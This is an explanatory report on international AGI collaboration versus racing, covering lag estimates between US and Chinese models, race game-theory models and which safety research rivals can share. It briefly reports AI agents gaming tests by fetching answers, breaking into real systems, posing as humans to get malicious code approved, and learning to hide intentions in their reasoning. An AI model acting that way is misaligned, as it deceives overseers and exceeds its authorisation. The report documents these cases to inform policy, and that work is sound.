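# Transparent international collaboration on AGI as an alternative to competition: feasibility and precedents

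## What does transparent collaboration on AGI mean, and what would it replace?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI able to do essentially all the intellectual work that people can do. A small number of companies, most of them American or Chinese, are competing to build it. Under transparent international collaboration, these companies and the governments that oversee them would tell one another more about what they are building and do some of the work together. Possible arrangements range from the mildest, a scientific report commissioned by many countries, to the most ambitious, a single organisation run by several states that would build AGI in place of competing companies.

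Researchers disagree about how capable a system must be to count as AGI. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, requires a system to do essentially all economically useful tasks that people do, and to do them more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. Others apply the term to less capable systems. This complicates drafting an agreement, because a duty that begins "when AGI arrives" would begin on a different date under each definition. The draft treaty attached to Forethought's proposal addresses this by letting an expert committee decide, if necessary, when a system has met the definition.

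Rules are easier to write for frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. A model consists of its weights, the numbers set during training, and anyone who has them can run the model and alter it. Developers of closed models keep the weights to themselves and sell access, while developers of open-weight models let anyone download them. Training and running a model both take compute, the computing power that developers count in operations, so weights are of little use without it. Moonshot AI, a start-up in Beijing, published the weights of its model Kimi K3 in the summer of 2026. They take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* cites a recommended set-up of 64 or more AI chips. Most people who can download the model don't have that many.

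On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The order, whose full text is in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, keeps the existing legal definition of AI for now. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* explains that this definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people have set, so it includes film recommenders. Researchers had long used "superintelligence" for AI far beyond the best human minds, and Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, described the change as a rebranding of AI with an existing term of art. The "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that the US and China announced in September is therefore about AI in general.

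### Who is competing, and how close they are

Companies build frontier models. In the US, the leaders are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In China, Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Z.ai are among the strongest, and they publish their models' weights. Governments mostly test, regulate and encourage. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that Trump has said the main thing that matters in the AI race is beating China.

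The best Chinese models trail the best American ones by a few months. Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who studies language models, measures the lag as the time since a closed model first reached the best open-weight model's current score. According to a Japanese-language summary, HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, the best open-weight model on December 3, 2026 was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points on his chosen index against 368 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. An earlier Anthropic model had reached Kimi's score 93 days before. The figure depends partly on the date of measurement, because the lag grows by a day each day until somebody releases a better open-weight model. It was only 64 days when Kimi K3.1 Pro came out.

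Other estimates range from about four to eight months. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag of open-weight models since January 2026 at four months, and Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, puts it at 4.4. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported that the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested two Chinese models on cyber tasks and placed them four to seven months behind, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

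The largest estimate comes from UK AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind and the gap to be widening. In *China is falling behind in the AI race*, The Decoder contrasted this with an independent index on which the gap had held roughly steady, and suspected CAISI of having a political agenda. The choice of tests probably explains some of the difference. CAISI found DeepSeek's model nearly level with the best models in mathematics but well behind in abstract reasoning, software and cybersecurity. Cybersecurity does seem to be a weak spot for Chinese models. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models averaged 28.5.

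All of these comparisons use models that developers have released or given to testers, so they omit any that a company has trained but not yet shown to anyone. This is a large gap in a rival's knowledge when the lead is a matter of months.

### Coordination, collaboration and cooperation

Writers on international politics use "cooperation", "coordination" and "collaboration" loosely, but Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) define them separately in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* Cooperation includes both coordination, in which the parties acknowledge shared views or agree on common goals that each then pursues on its own, and collaboration, in which they pursue the goals jointly.

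One example of coordination is the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), which ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union issued at the AI Seoul Summit on May 22. The ministers affirmed a "shared intent" to steer AI towards good uses and planned to share evaluation datasets "as appropriate". They also hoped to have proposals on thresholds for severe risk ready for the next summit, in France. The statement was not binding, and China did not sign it.

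As an example of collaboration, Bucknall and colleagues cite the test that the American and British institutes ran on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024. With access to the model for a limited period, both institutes examined its abilities in biology, cybersecurity and software development, tried to break its safeguards, and gave Anthropic their findings before the release. Even so, much of the work ran in parallel. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes "separate but complementary tests". In cybersecurity, the Americans set 40 publicly available challenges and the British set 47, including 32 they had developed privately. In biology, the British chose not to publish their findings. Coordination and collaboration therefore differ by degree, and even close allies working on the same model kept some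 things back.

Bucknall and colleagues draw on the history of other technologies to give several reasons why rivals would do either. Some risks cross borders, and no single state can manage them. A state in the lead may gain by giving a safety technique away, and regular contact makes it less likely that one side misreads the other. Some projects also cost more than one state can afford. But collaboration could also leave a rival with better AI, or with secrets that bear on national security.

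### What is disclosed, to whom and when

A transparency commitment, as used here, is a promise to disclose stated facts about AI development to named parties at stated times. Calling an arrangement "transparent" is vague without those details. Moonshot, for example, offered Kimi K3's weights to the whole world, but weights don't show what data a model was trained on. Mozilla counted 16 notable open releases, and none included the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative, the body that defines "open source", asks for.

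Before a frontier model is trained, there is nothing to test, but the company can disclose its plans, including how much compute it will use, what it hopes the model will be able to do, and which warning signs would make it stop. Its own government could use the compute figure to get testers ready. A competitor could use the same figure to guess how strong the next product will be and when it will appear, and might hurry in response. A confidential notice to a regulator could therefore have quite different effects from a post on the company's website, even with identical wording. A notice that arrives after the training run has ended comes too late for anyone to object.

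Once a model is finished, a company can let outsiders test it before release, though the access they get varies. For the comparison with Kimi K3, the British and American institutes tested closed American models with some safeguards switched off to see the most the models could do. The public gets those models with the safeguards on. A promise of access before release does not include a promise of findings before release. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, which helped CAISI's team understand how the system worked. The team later attacked the released version and found two security holes that could have let an intruder take control of the computer the agent was using.

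Access to new models became a diplomatic question in September 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, citing Politico, reported that the White House had asked the two companies to keep new models from UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. Earlier that month Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving any organisation outside the US access to it. By mid-October the British institute was testing the latest models again, but Britain has no major AI developer of its own and depends on voluntary agreements with foreign ones. Its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, conceded in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" has to be clear-eyed about how permanent any such outcome is. British testers could see much the same models as the American government,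 but only when Washington and the companies found it acceptable.

After an accident, the useful facts are different again: what the model did, how it got the chance, who was affected and whether other models might do the same. The summer of 2026 supplied several cases, which The Indian Express set side by side:

- OpenAI disclosed in July that two of its agents had exploited weaknesses in their test environment and fetched the answers to a test from Hugging Face, an outside platform for AI developers.
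- Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three in which its models had broken into the systems of real organisations.
- UK AISI reported in August that agents running on models from both companies had acted without permission during its own tests. One agent invented online identities to pose as a human while it sought approval to run malicious code on a live website.

In all three cases the developer or the tester told the public. But a rival company would want enough technical detail to check its own models, and a victim would want to hear before everybody else. The victim may also be a foreign government. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* reported Narayan's account of a case in Australia, where an OpenAI agent reached information on a government website it had no authority to see. Anthropic's review found break-ins in old test runs, so a rule that requires notice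 within a set number of days has to specify whether the period starts at the accident or at its discovery.

### Six arrangements

Proposals for cooperation on advanced AI fall into six kinds, listed here from the one that requires the least disclosure to the one that requires shared control.

1. Shared scientific assessment: experts from many countries write a common account of what advanced AI can do and what risks it carries. The ministers in Seoul backed one, the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI.
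2. Incident notification: one government or company tells another about a serious AI failure or misuse. The US and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for this, though Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would qualify.
3. Exchange of safety research: the parties pass each other methods for testing, understanding, securing or correcting AI systems. Britain and Canada promised regular exchanges on evaluation methods in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership*.
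4. Joint testing: bodies from more than one country or company evaluate the same model, as the British and American institutes did with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Kimi K3.
5. Declared and inspected development: developers declare facts such as the size and location of their large training runs, and outside inspectors check that the declarations are true.
6. A joint project: several states develop advanced AI together through a single organisation that they sponsor and oversee.

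States do not have to take these in order. The United States and China have agreed on a channel for incidents but not on testing each other's models, and the United Kingdom and Canada are exploring coordinated tests while they exchange methods.

The arrangements also differ in what they would replace. Assessments, incident notices, research exchanges and joint tests would replace guesswork about rivals and voluntary disclosures, but companies would compete as they do now. Inspection would go further, because developers could no longer keep the scale of their work secret. Only a joint project would end competition, and then only among its members, who in Forethought's version agree to stop training frontier models on their own.

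Replacing competition would have drawbacks. Competition has given customers cheap models as well as strong ones. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than a comparable small OpenAI model in five of CAISI's seven tests. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September that governments should avoid new international structures that could constrain innovation. Forethought tentatively prefers an international project to the alternatives it considers feasible, but grants that well-regulated private companies might innovate more, and that a single project could concentrate power and make worse decisions.

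## Does sharing information make a race safer or more dangerous?

Disclosure can make a race safer or more dangerous, because a company may hurry if it learns that a rival is close behind, or take its time if the rival is far behind. Several researchers have built mathematical models to work out when disclosure has each effect. In these models, a developer can go faster by taking fewer precautions, but if its AI causes a disaster, everyone suffers, including the developer.

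### Two teams, with numbers

Much of this work starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, µ. It then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, so adding safety lowers the score by the same amount, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever precautions the losers took.

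A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team would want to change on its own. They do this for teams that know nobody's capability (not even their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's.

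Suppose there are two teams, with e = 1 and µ = 2. Team A has a capability of 1.2 and team B has 1.0.

If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, both choose complete safety. Cutting safety by a small amount, ε, would raise a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the cut would also add ε to the risk of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway. For n teams, the gain and loss balance at a safety level of s = µ/(en), which is exactly 1, or complete safety, in this example. A therefore wins without a disaster.

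If each team knows only its own capability, the equilibrium safety level is s = c/(en − e + 1), which here is half of c. A chooses a safety level of 0.6 and B chooses 0.5. A wins by 0.6 to 0.5, with a 40% risk of disaster.

If both capabilities are public, A can see that B would score 1.0 by dropping every precaution. A has to match that score, so its safety level can be no higher than 0.2. A still wins, but the risk doubles to 80%.

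If the teams are further apart, with A's capability at 1.6 and B's at 0.4, A would choose a safety level of 0.8 under secrecy, for a 20% risk. With public capabilities, A can see that B cannot catch up, so it chooses complete safety and the risk falls to zero.

Averaged over every possible draw of capabilities, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these risks of disaster:

| Setting | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
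|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

In the original setting, making capabilities public raises the risk from 33% to 42%. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, a harm that comes from true knowledge. They state the result without qualification in their abstract but acknowledge in the body of the paper that it doesn't always hold. With µ = 1 and e = 0.5, secrecy is more dangerous. Weak teams that know only their own capability take few precautions, and one of them can win only if its rivals are weak too, which happens often when µ is small. Openness is dangerous when the top two teams are close, but with lower enmity even close rivals keep some precautions.

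Halving enmity cuts the risk by almost half in both realistic conditions, because B now benefits somewhat from A's success and will no longer abandon every precaution to prevent it. Adding teams usually raises the risk. The exception is a race under secrecy in which capability matters far more than risk-taking. At µ = 6 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 2% to 0.5%, because a weak winner becomes less likely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Those programmes are less worrying than 72 teams in the model would be, because the model gives every team an equal chance of being the strongest, which most of the programmes surely did not have.

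The safest column in the table assumes that developers don't know their own capabilities, which is no longer realistic. In 2013, researchers had so little idea how hard AI would be that Armstrong and colleagues could describe them this way. Today's developers test their models constantly, so the practical choice is between keeping the results private and making them public.

### How luck changes the answer

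In the model so far, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop that assumption but keep most of the rest of the model. In their version, the leading team wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−m × d)), where d is its lead in score and m is a number they call decisiveness. With a lead of 0.2, the leader wins 55% of the time at m = 1 and 88% of the time at m = 10. As m grows without limit, luck disappears and the results match those of Armstrong and colleagues.

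Races are generally more dangerous when they are more decisive, meaning that luck plays a smaller part in who wins. Decisiveness also determines whether openness helps. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, secrecy is riskier than openness when decisiveness (m) is below 6, and the reverse is true above 6. When luck plays a large part, skipping precautions gains a team little, so two rivals who know they are close both become careful again. Teams that can't see each other's progress adjust more slowly.

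The two papers therefore disagree less than their abstracts suggest. Both assume that the teams' information is accurate, that who knows what is fixed in advance, and that the teams cannot make a deal. Their assumptions differ on how reliably the better-prepared team wins.

Nobody has measured m for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be low in new fields and to rise as the goal becomes clearer, as it did with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly accurately when they would have a bomb, and in 1944 they spent 0.4% of GDP on it. Chinese models have lagged behind American ones by a steady margin, which suggests that better resources now produce better models fairly reliably. That would make m relatively high for AI, and disclosing progress is riskier when m is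 high.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also offer four historical cases, one for each combination of secrecy or openness with a small or large gap. In one, the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in October 1957, and the Americans, who were close behind, rushed a satellite into orbit four months later. In another, South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons by 1990 without setting off a race. In a third, Argentina and Brazil could have built nuclear weapons but didn't, and everyone knew how far ahead the nuclear powers were.

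The fourth case is the most useful for judging disclosure. Also in 1957, Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The US built as fast as it could. In 1961 it learned that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles to its own 40, and by 1965 it had over 1,000. A truthful Soviet disclosure might have prevented much of this buildup, but a boast that nobody could check made it worse. These four cases don't test the theory, because they were picked to fill four boxes, and South Africa's neighbours may have had other reasons not to race.

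There is a little evidence on how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development. Those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and players also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. Participants were playing a game, without the lawyers and regulators a company would have, but the results suggest that a developer could act less safely if it learns it is behind, and more safely if it sees that the leader has behaved safely.

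The percentages above also rest on the assumption that only the winner's precautions affect the outcome. This makes them look too optimistic for AI, because companies that come second release their models too. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions matter too, both sides chose less safety, because each bore only part of the harm from its own carelessness.

### Progress, safety methods and intentions

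So far "information" has meant capability, but developers can disclose other things. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) considers openness about code and science, capabilities, safety techniques and goals separately, and reaches different conclusions about them. At the time, the leading developers published much of their research, and open approaches "still seemed to be in the ascendant", as the think tank Chatham House later put it.

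Publishing a model's capabilities is different from publishing the methods behind them. Sharing code and algorithms brings more developers close to the frontier, because they then differ only in compute and data. Bostrom worries that the leader would then be unable to pause. If making an AI controllable takes six months of extra work after the rest of the system is finished, any team that stops to do this work in a tight race loses the lead to a less careful one. The more teams there are near the front, the more likely it is that at least one will skip it. The same applies if a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. However, wide access also makes it harder for a small group to keep the benefits of AI for itself.

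Openness about capabilities alone helps governments and the public prepare, but it may also intensify the race, for the reasons set out in the models.

Bostrom finds openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good" so long as it doesn't give away much else. In the race model, if a shared technique halves the speed a team gives up for each unit of safety, differences in capability count for twice as much by comparison, which has the same effect as doubling µ. As the bottom row of the table shows, the risk then falls from 33% to 8% under secrecy and from 42% to 23% under openness. These figures account for teams readjusting their precautions once safety slows them down less, but not for a technique that also makes the weaker team's AI more capable, which would narrow the gap.

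Outsiders may also be better at finding safety problems than at improving performance. Bostrom argues that a developer can easily fool itself about how safe its system is, but gets constant feedback about how capable it is.

Disclosing intentions can reduce enmity between teams. A team that expects to share in a rival's success has less reason to hurry, so Bostrom favours openness about goals and governance, along with ties such as joint research ventures and holding stock in one another. OpenAI went further in 2018, promising to stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. But such promises are easy to make and to drop. A developer can publish freely now and stop when it matters, and Bostrom points out that a reversible policy of openness doesn't commit anybody to sharing the benefits.

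### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

The race models take the players' motives as given. Simpler models address whether a state or company would want to race at all. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Applied to a race, this means each side wants to hold back if the other does, and to race only if the other races.

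*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) starts with the prisoner's dilemma that supporters of racing have in mind, then revises the payoffs. The middle column below shows the result of two of these revisions. The last column lowers the value of racing alone once more, which gives a stag hunt. The payoffs are for one side, and only their order matters.

| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | After two revisions | Stag hunt |
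|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| This side races alone | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| The other side races alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1 because of the risk of catastrophe, and the value of racing alone from 4 to 3 because the winner may not dominate anyone. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is true only in a narrow sense, because in the middle column a state loses nothing by racing if its rival holds back and gains by racing if its rival races. A cautious government would therefore still race. Restraint becomes attractive only when racing alone is worth less than mutual restraint.

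Even then, restraint depends on trusting the rival to hold back too. If p is the probability that it will, restraint in the stag hunt is worth 3p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so restraint is better when p is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is better whatever the value of p.

This way of comparing the options comes from Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. They were writing about companies, and by "cooperate" they mean keeping up an acceptable level of investment in safety, security and social benefit. Companies that do so can go on competing over everything else. Five factors make it likelier:

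- High trust: each company is more confident that the others will cooperate.
- Shared upside: cooperation by everyone is worth more.
- Low exposure: a company that cooperates while others don't has less to lose.
- Low advantage: a company that exploits the others' cooperation has less to gain.
- Shared downside: the outcome when nobody cooperates is worse.

The most direct effect of transparency is on trust. A company that shows what it is doing gives the others a reason to expect cooperation, and their response gives it a reason to continue. Distrust reinforces itself in the same way. Askell and colleagues note that close competition makes cooperation harder, because a small betrayal can be enough to win the lead.

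Other industries have given companies stronger incentives to be careful. Drug companies also want to reach the market first, but regulators, courts and customers punish them heavily enough for unsafe drugs to prevent a race to the bottom. Repeated interaction also helps, because players who expect to meet again can retaliate for a betrayal, which makes a prisoner's dilemma more like a stag hunt. Very rapid progress in AI would remove this advantage, because the first betrayal might decide the outcome.

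States can also change the payoffs with a trade. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes one in which the lagging state agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of being ahead are high, this trade prevents a race only if the gap between the two states is neither too large nor too small.

### Keeping a lead or refusing to race

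Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants a coalition of democratic states, which he calls an "entente," to keep its lead in AI and use it for safety. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct the reasoning behind this kind of view. They say it assumes that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it first could dominate everyone else, that an authoritarian winner would be a disaster for the losers, and that somebody else is racing or soon will be. Supporters add that researchers need advanced models to learn how to make advanced models safe, so a slowdown would also delay safety work.

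The race models partly support this position. A leader that knows it is far ahead can take every precaution and still win, as team A could with a capability of 1.6 against 0.4. Bostrom likewise thinks a large lead would give the front-runner time to install controls.

But a pause that relies on the US lead can't last longer than that lead. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for slower development and wrote that even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also insisted that China must not overtake the US and its allies, and backed limits on chip exports and stronger protection against theft. A lead of four to eight months is too short for a pause of a year or two, so the US would have to widen its lead or reach an agreement with China. Exame's *A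 'guerra fria da IA'* (2026) reports that Amodei called a Chinese refusal to slow down the "hardest dilemma" in his plan. Trump rejected the plan and a Chinese state newspaper attacked it, while Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with Trump.

Widening the lead carries a danger missing from the simplest race model, in which a rival left far behind does no harm. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a later model of rival states, if the rivals are only moderately hostile, the laggard leaves a risky technology alone until it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report from related work that a larger gap raises the risk when enmity is high. Whether a lead improves safety therefore depends partly on how threatened the other side feels, and export controls meant to enlarge the lead are likely to make it feel more threatened.

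Opponents of racing, including the physicist Max Tegmark, think it has greater drawbacks and smaller benefits than its supporters suppose. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five routes to catastrophe, among them misuse of AGI by whoever controls it, preventive war, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems. Solving the technical problem of making AI do what its designers intend would remove only one. Preventing the others requires laws, treaties and institutions, which can't develop much faster than they do now.

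Even if safety research needs advanced models, racing leaves less time to study each one. If it doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of models before a stronger one arrives. Much safety research also consists of tests that show whether a model is dangerous, and the results are of little use to a developer that can't stop for fear of falling behind.

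A state with slightly better AI than its rival may not be able to dominate that rival, which can sabotage its data centres or steal its model weights. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level scale of security, where only the top level would keep out a determined major power. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the US can't just stop while China continues, but asks how a small advantage in models becomes military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. If AI does become powerful enough to outweigh these, he adds, it isn't clear why the US would still control it.

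These objections seem strong against the idea that winning the race would settle matters. They are weaker as advice to a government whose rival is already racing, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a state should do if it were certain its rival was racing. They argue that no state can be certain, because its own restraint makes its rival less likely to race. In 2025 they could still argue that no real race to AGI was under way, because government investment was low and researchers moved freely. That is harder to maintain now that the American president says that whoever wins AI wins. Commercial rivalry would also remain if the two governments stopped racing. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, and observes that Amodei's own company is winning that race.

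A government's beliefs about its rival can matter more than the rival's actions. The Manhattan Project began out of fear of a German atomic bomb, but Germany never came close to building one. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the American bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

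## Which safety research can rivals share without giving away an advantage?

Bostrom approves of openness about safety techniques so long as it reveals little else, but sharing a technique often reveals more than that. A method that makes a model easier to control often also makes it more useful, and a test for dangerous knowledge has to contain some of that knowledge. Rivals therefore have to assess each piece of safety research separately before sharing it.

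### When a safety method makes models better

A capability externality is a gain in what AI can do that comes as a side effect of safety research. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, a model writes several answers to the same request and people choose the ones they prefer. A second model learns to predict those choices, and developers then train the first model to write answers that the second scores highly. This teaches behaviour that nobody can fully spell out in rules, such as being helpful without doing harm. It also helped turn programs that continued a piece of text into assistants that follow instructions, which far more people wanted to use.

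RLHF also works for whatever values the trainer prefers. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from an American think tank, points out that developers could use it to instil freedom and equality or Chinese Communist Party ideology. The commentary adds that developers can turn a test of how well a model assists cyberattacks into training for them, and that interpretability research, which examines the inner workings of models partly to find out whether they are safe, has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs. Efficiency is especially valuable to Chinese developers because American export controls limit their supply of advanced chips.

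RAND also worries that safety research may speed up deployment, just as "seatbelts and brakes" encourage faster driving. A country with more reliable AI may put it into weapons or essential services sooner, where its remaining failures could start a crisis. The concern is reasonable, but it applies equally to safety research that a country does alone.

The race model of Armstrong and colleagues can be used to estimate roughly how large an externality would cancel the benefit. In the earlier example with public capabilities of 1.2 and 1.0 and full enmity, the risk of disaster was 80%. Suppose the two teams jointly develop a technique that halves the speed a team gives up for each unit of safety. The leader can then maintain a safety level of 0.4 instead of 0.2, so the risk falls to 60%. If the research also adds 0.1 to both teams' capabilities, the risk stays at 60% because the lead hasn't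 changed. If it adds 0.1 to the weaker team's capability alone, the lead halves and the risk returns to 80%. A slightly larger gain for the weaker team would make the risk higher than it was without the joint work. But an equal gain for both teams looks harmless only because the model leaves out the possibility that stronger AI is more dangerous in itself.

### Four risks and four areas of research

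Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks in doing safety research with a rival:

- Advancing the frontier: the work makes AI more capable for everyone, including in harmful ways.
- Helping the rival more: the rival gains capability relative to the state that shares.
- Exposing sensitive information: the work reveals secrets about other strategic technology. To estimate how much damage AI could do to a country's digital infrastructure, for example, researchers may need to know where that infrastructure is weak.
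- Giving an opening for harm: the rival hides a backdoor in shared software, say, or misuses shared computers.

They then rate four areas of research against these risks.

| Area | Advancing the frontier | Helping the rival more | Exposing sensitive information | Opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
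| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Protocols are written procedures and standards, such as the safety frameworks in which companies set out when a model would be too dangerous to release. They get the lowest risk ratings because they mostly record what all parties already know. The parties can leave out anything related to national security, and no party needs access to another's AI. The remaining risk is that states and companies will use standard-setting to advance their own interests, as they often do.

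Verification methods check claims about an AI system, such as how much compute a training run used. Confirming what a developer has already declared doesn't normally improve its model, although some mathematical methods could reveal properties that nobody knew about. The greater concern is that the parties could learn sensitive information in the process. Designing a checking device for AI chips may require detailed knowledge of the chips, and an inspector in a data centre might notice how its owner protects it. A rival helping to build the device could also add a hidden flaw that lets it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

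Infrastructure covers the computers and software that safety researchers use. A shared computing cluster could run safety experiments, but a participant could also tamper with it or use it to build something harmful. Connecting it to existing national systems might expose how those systems work. Sharing a cluster does give partners a better chance of noticing what the others do with it. Simpler tools carry much less risk. Examples include UK AISI's Inspect and Singapore's Project Moonshot (unrelated to the company Moonshot AI), which are software for running tests on models.

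Evaluations measure what a model can do and how it behaves. They don't improve a model directly, but testers have to draw out its best performance, and their techniques can be valuable. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" markedly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers now build that instruction into their products. Tests in areas such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks also contain specialist knowledge. Tests for false or biased statements avoid most of these problems.

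The ratings are judgements, and none of the paper's 22 authors gives a Chinese affiliation, so the Chinese government might rate the same work differently. Bucknall and colleagues leave the benefits of cooperation in each area to later research. Omitting the benefits favours protocols, which are safe to share partly because they contain little that is new. A state might reasonably accept a moderate risk to get a better test but refuse a minimal risk for a standard that nobody will follow.

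### A definition, a test and a training method

A specific proposal can be safer or riskier than its research area as a whole. A shared definition of an AI incident, for example, is extremely safe because it makes no model more capable and reveals almost nothing, although a government's choice of categories may hint at what it fears. The main risk is that a state could press for wording that excludes its own accidents when the definition is negotiated.

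A definition of "incident" that required actual damage to somebody's systems would cover the break-ins that Anthropic found in its test runs, but it might leave out the agent that UK AISI caught inventing identities to get malicious code approved. The planned incident channel between the US and China won't be of much use until the two countries agree on a definition. Incident reports are more sensitive than the definition, because an account of how an agent got out of its test environment may describe a weakness that the recipient could exploit.

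A test of a model's biological-weapons knowledge is harder to share. It consists of questions, correct answers, methods for getting the model to do its best, and a score above which the model counts as dangerous. The questions would do little to advance AI in general, but the methods could improve a rival's models. Experts who write the answers may have to draw on knowledge of which steps in making a weapon are difficult, which a weapons programme or a terrorist would want. A state trying to build a dangerous model could use the score to track its progress.

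Rivals could still share parts of the test. They could agree on its general design and on what score is too high, practise on harmless questions that require similar skills, and each keep their own questions secret. They could not check each other's results exactly, but they would mean roughly the same thing by "dangerous". Early trials suggest that testers may also be able to keep their questions private by using secure environments.

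Sharing a new method for alignment training, which aims to make a model behave as its developers intend, carries all four risks. If the method works, customers will trust the model with more tasks, as happened with RLHF. A developer that is behind gains more from the full details than a leader that already had them. The details may also reveal how a company prepares its data and organises its training. Anyone who knows how to train a model to refuse harmful requests also has a good idea of how to train it to accept them.

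Bucknall and colleagues don't rate training methods, although they are central to making AI safe. A company might be more willing to share its failures. For example, researchers have found that training a model to keep bad intentions out of its written reasoning can teach it to hide them. Sharing this finding would help a rival avoid a dangerous mistake without doing much to improve the rival's products.

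### What researchers agreed on in Singapore

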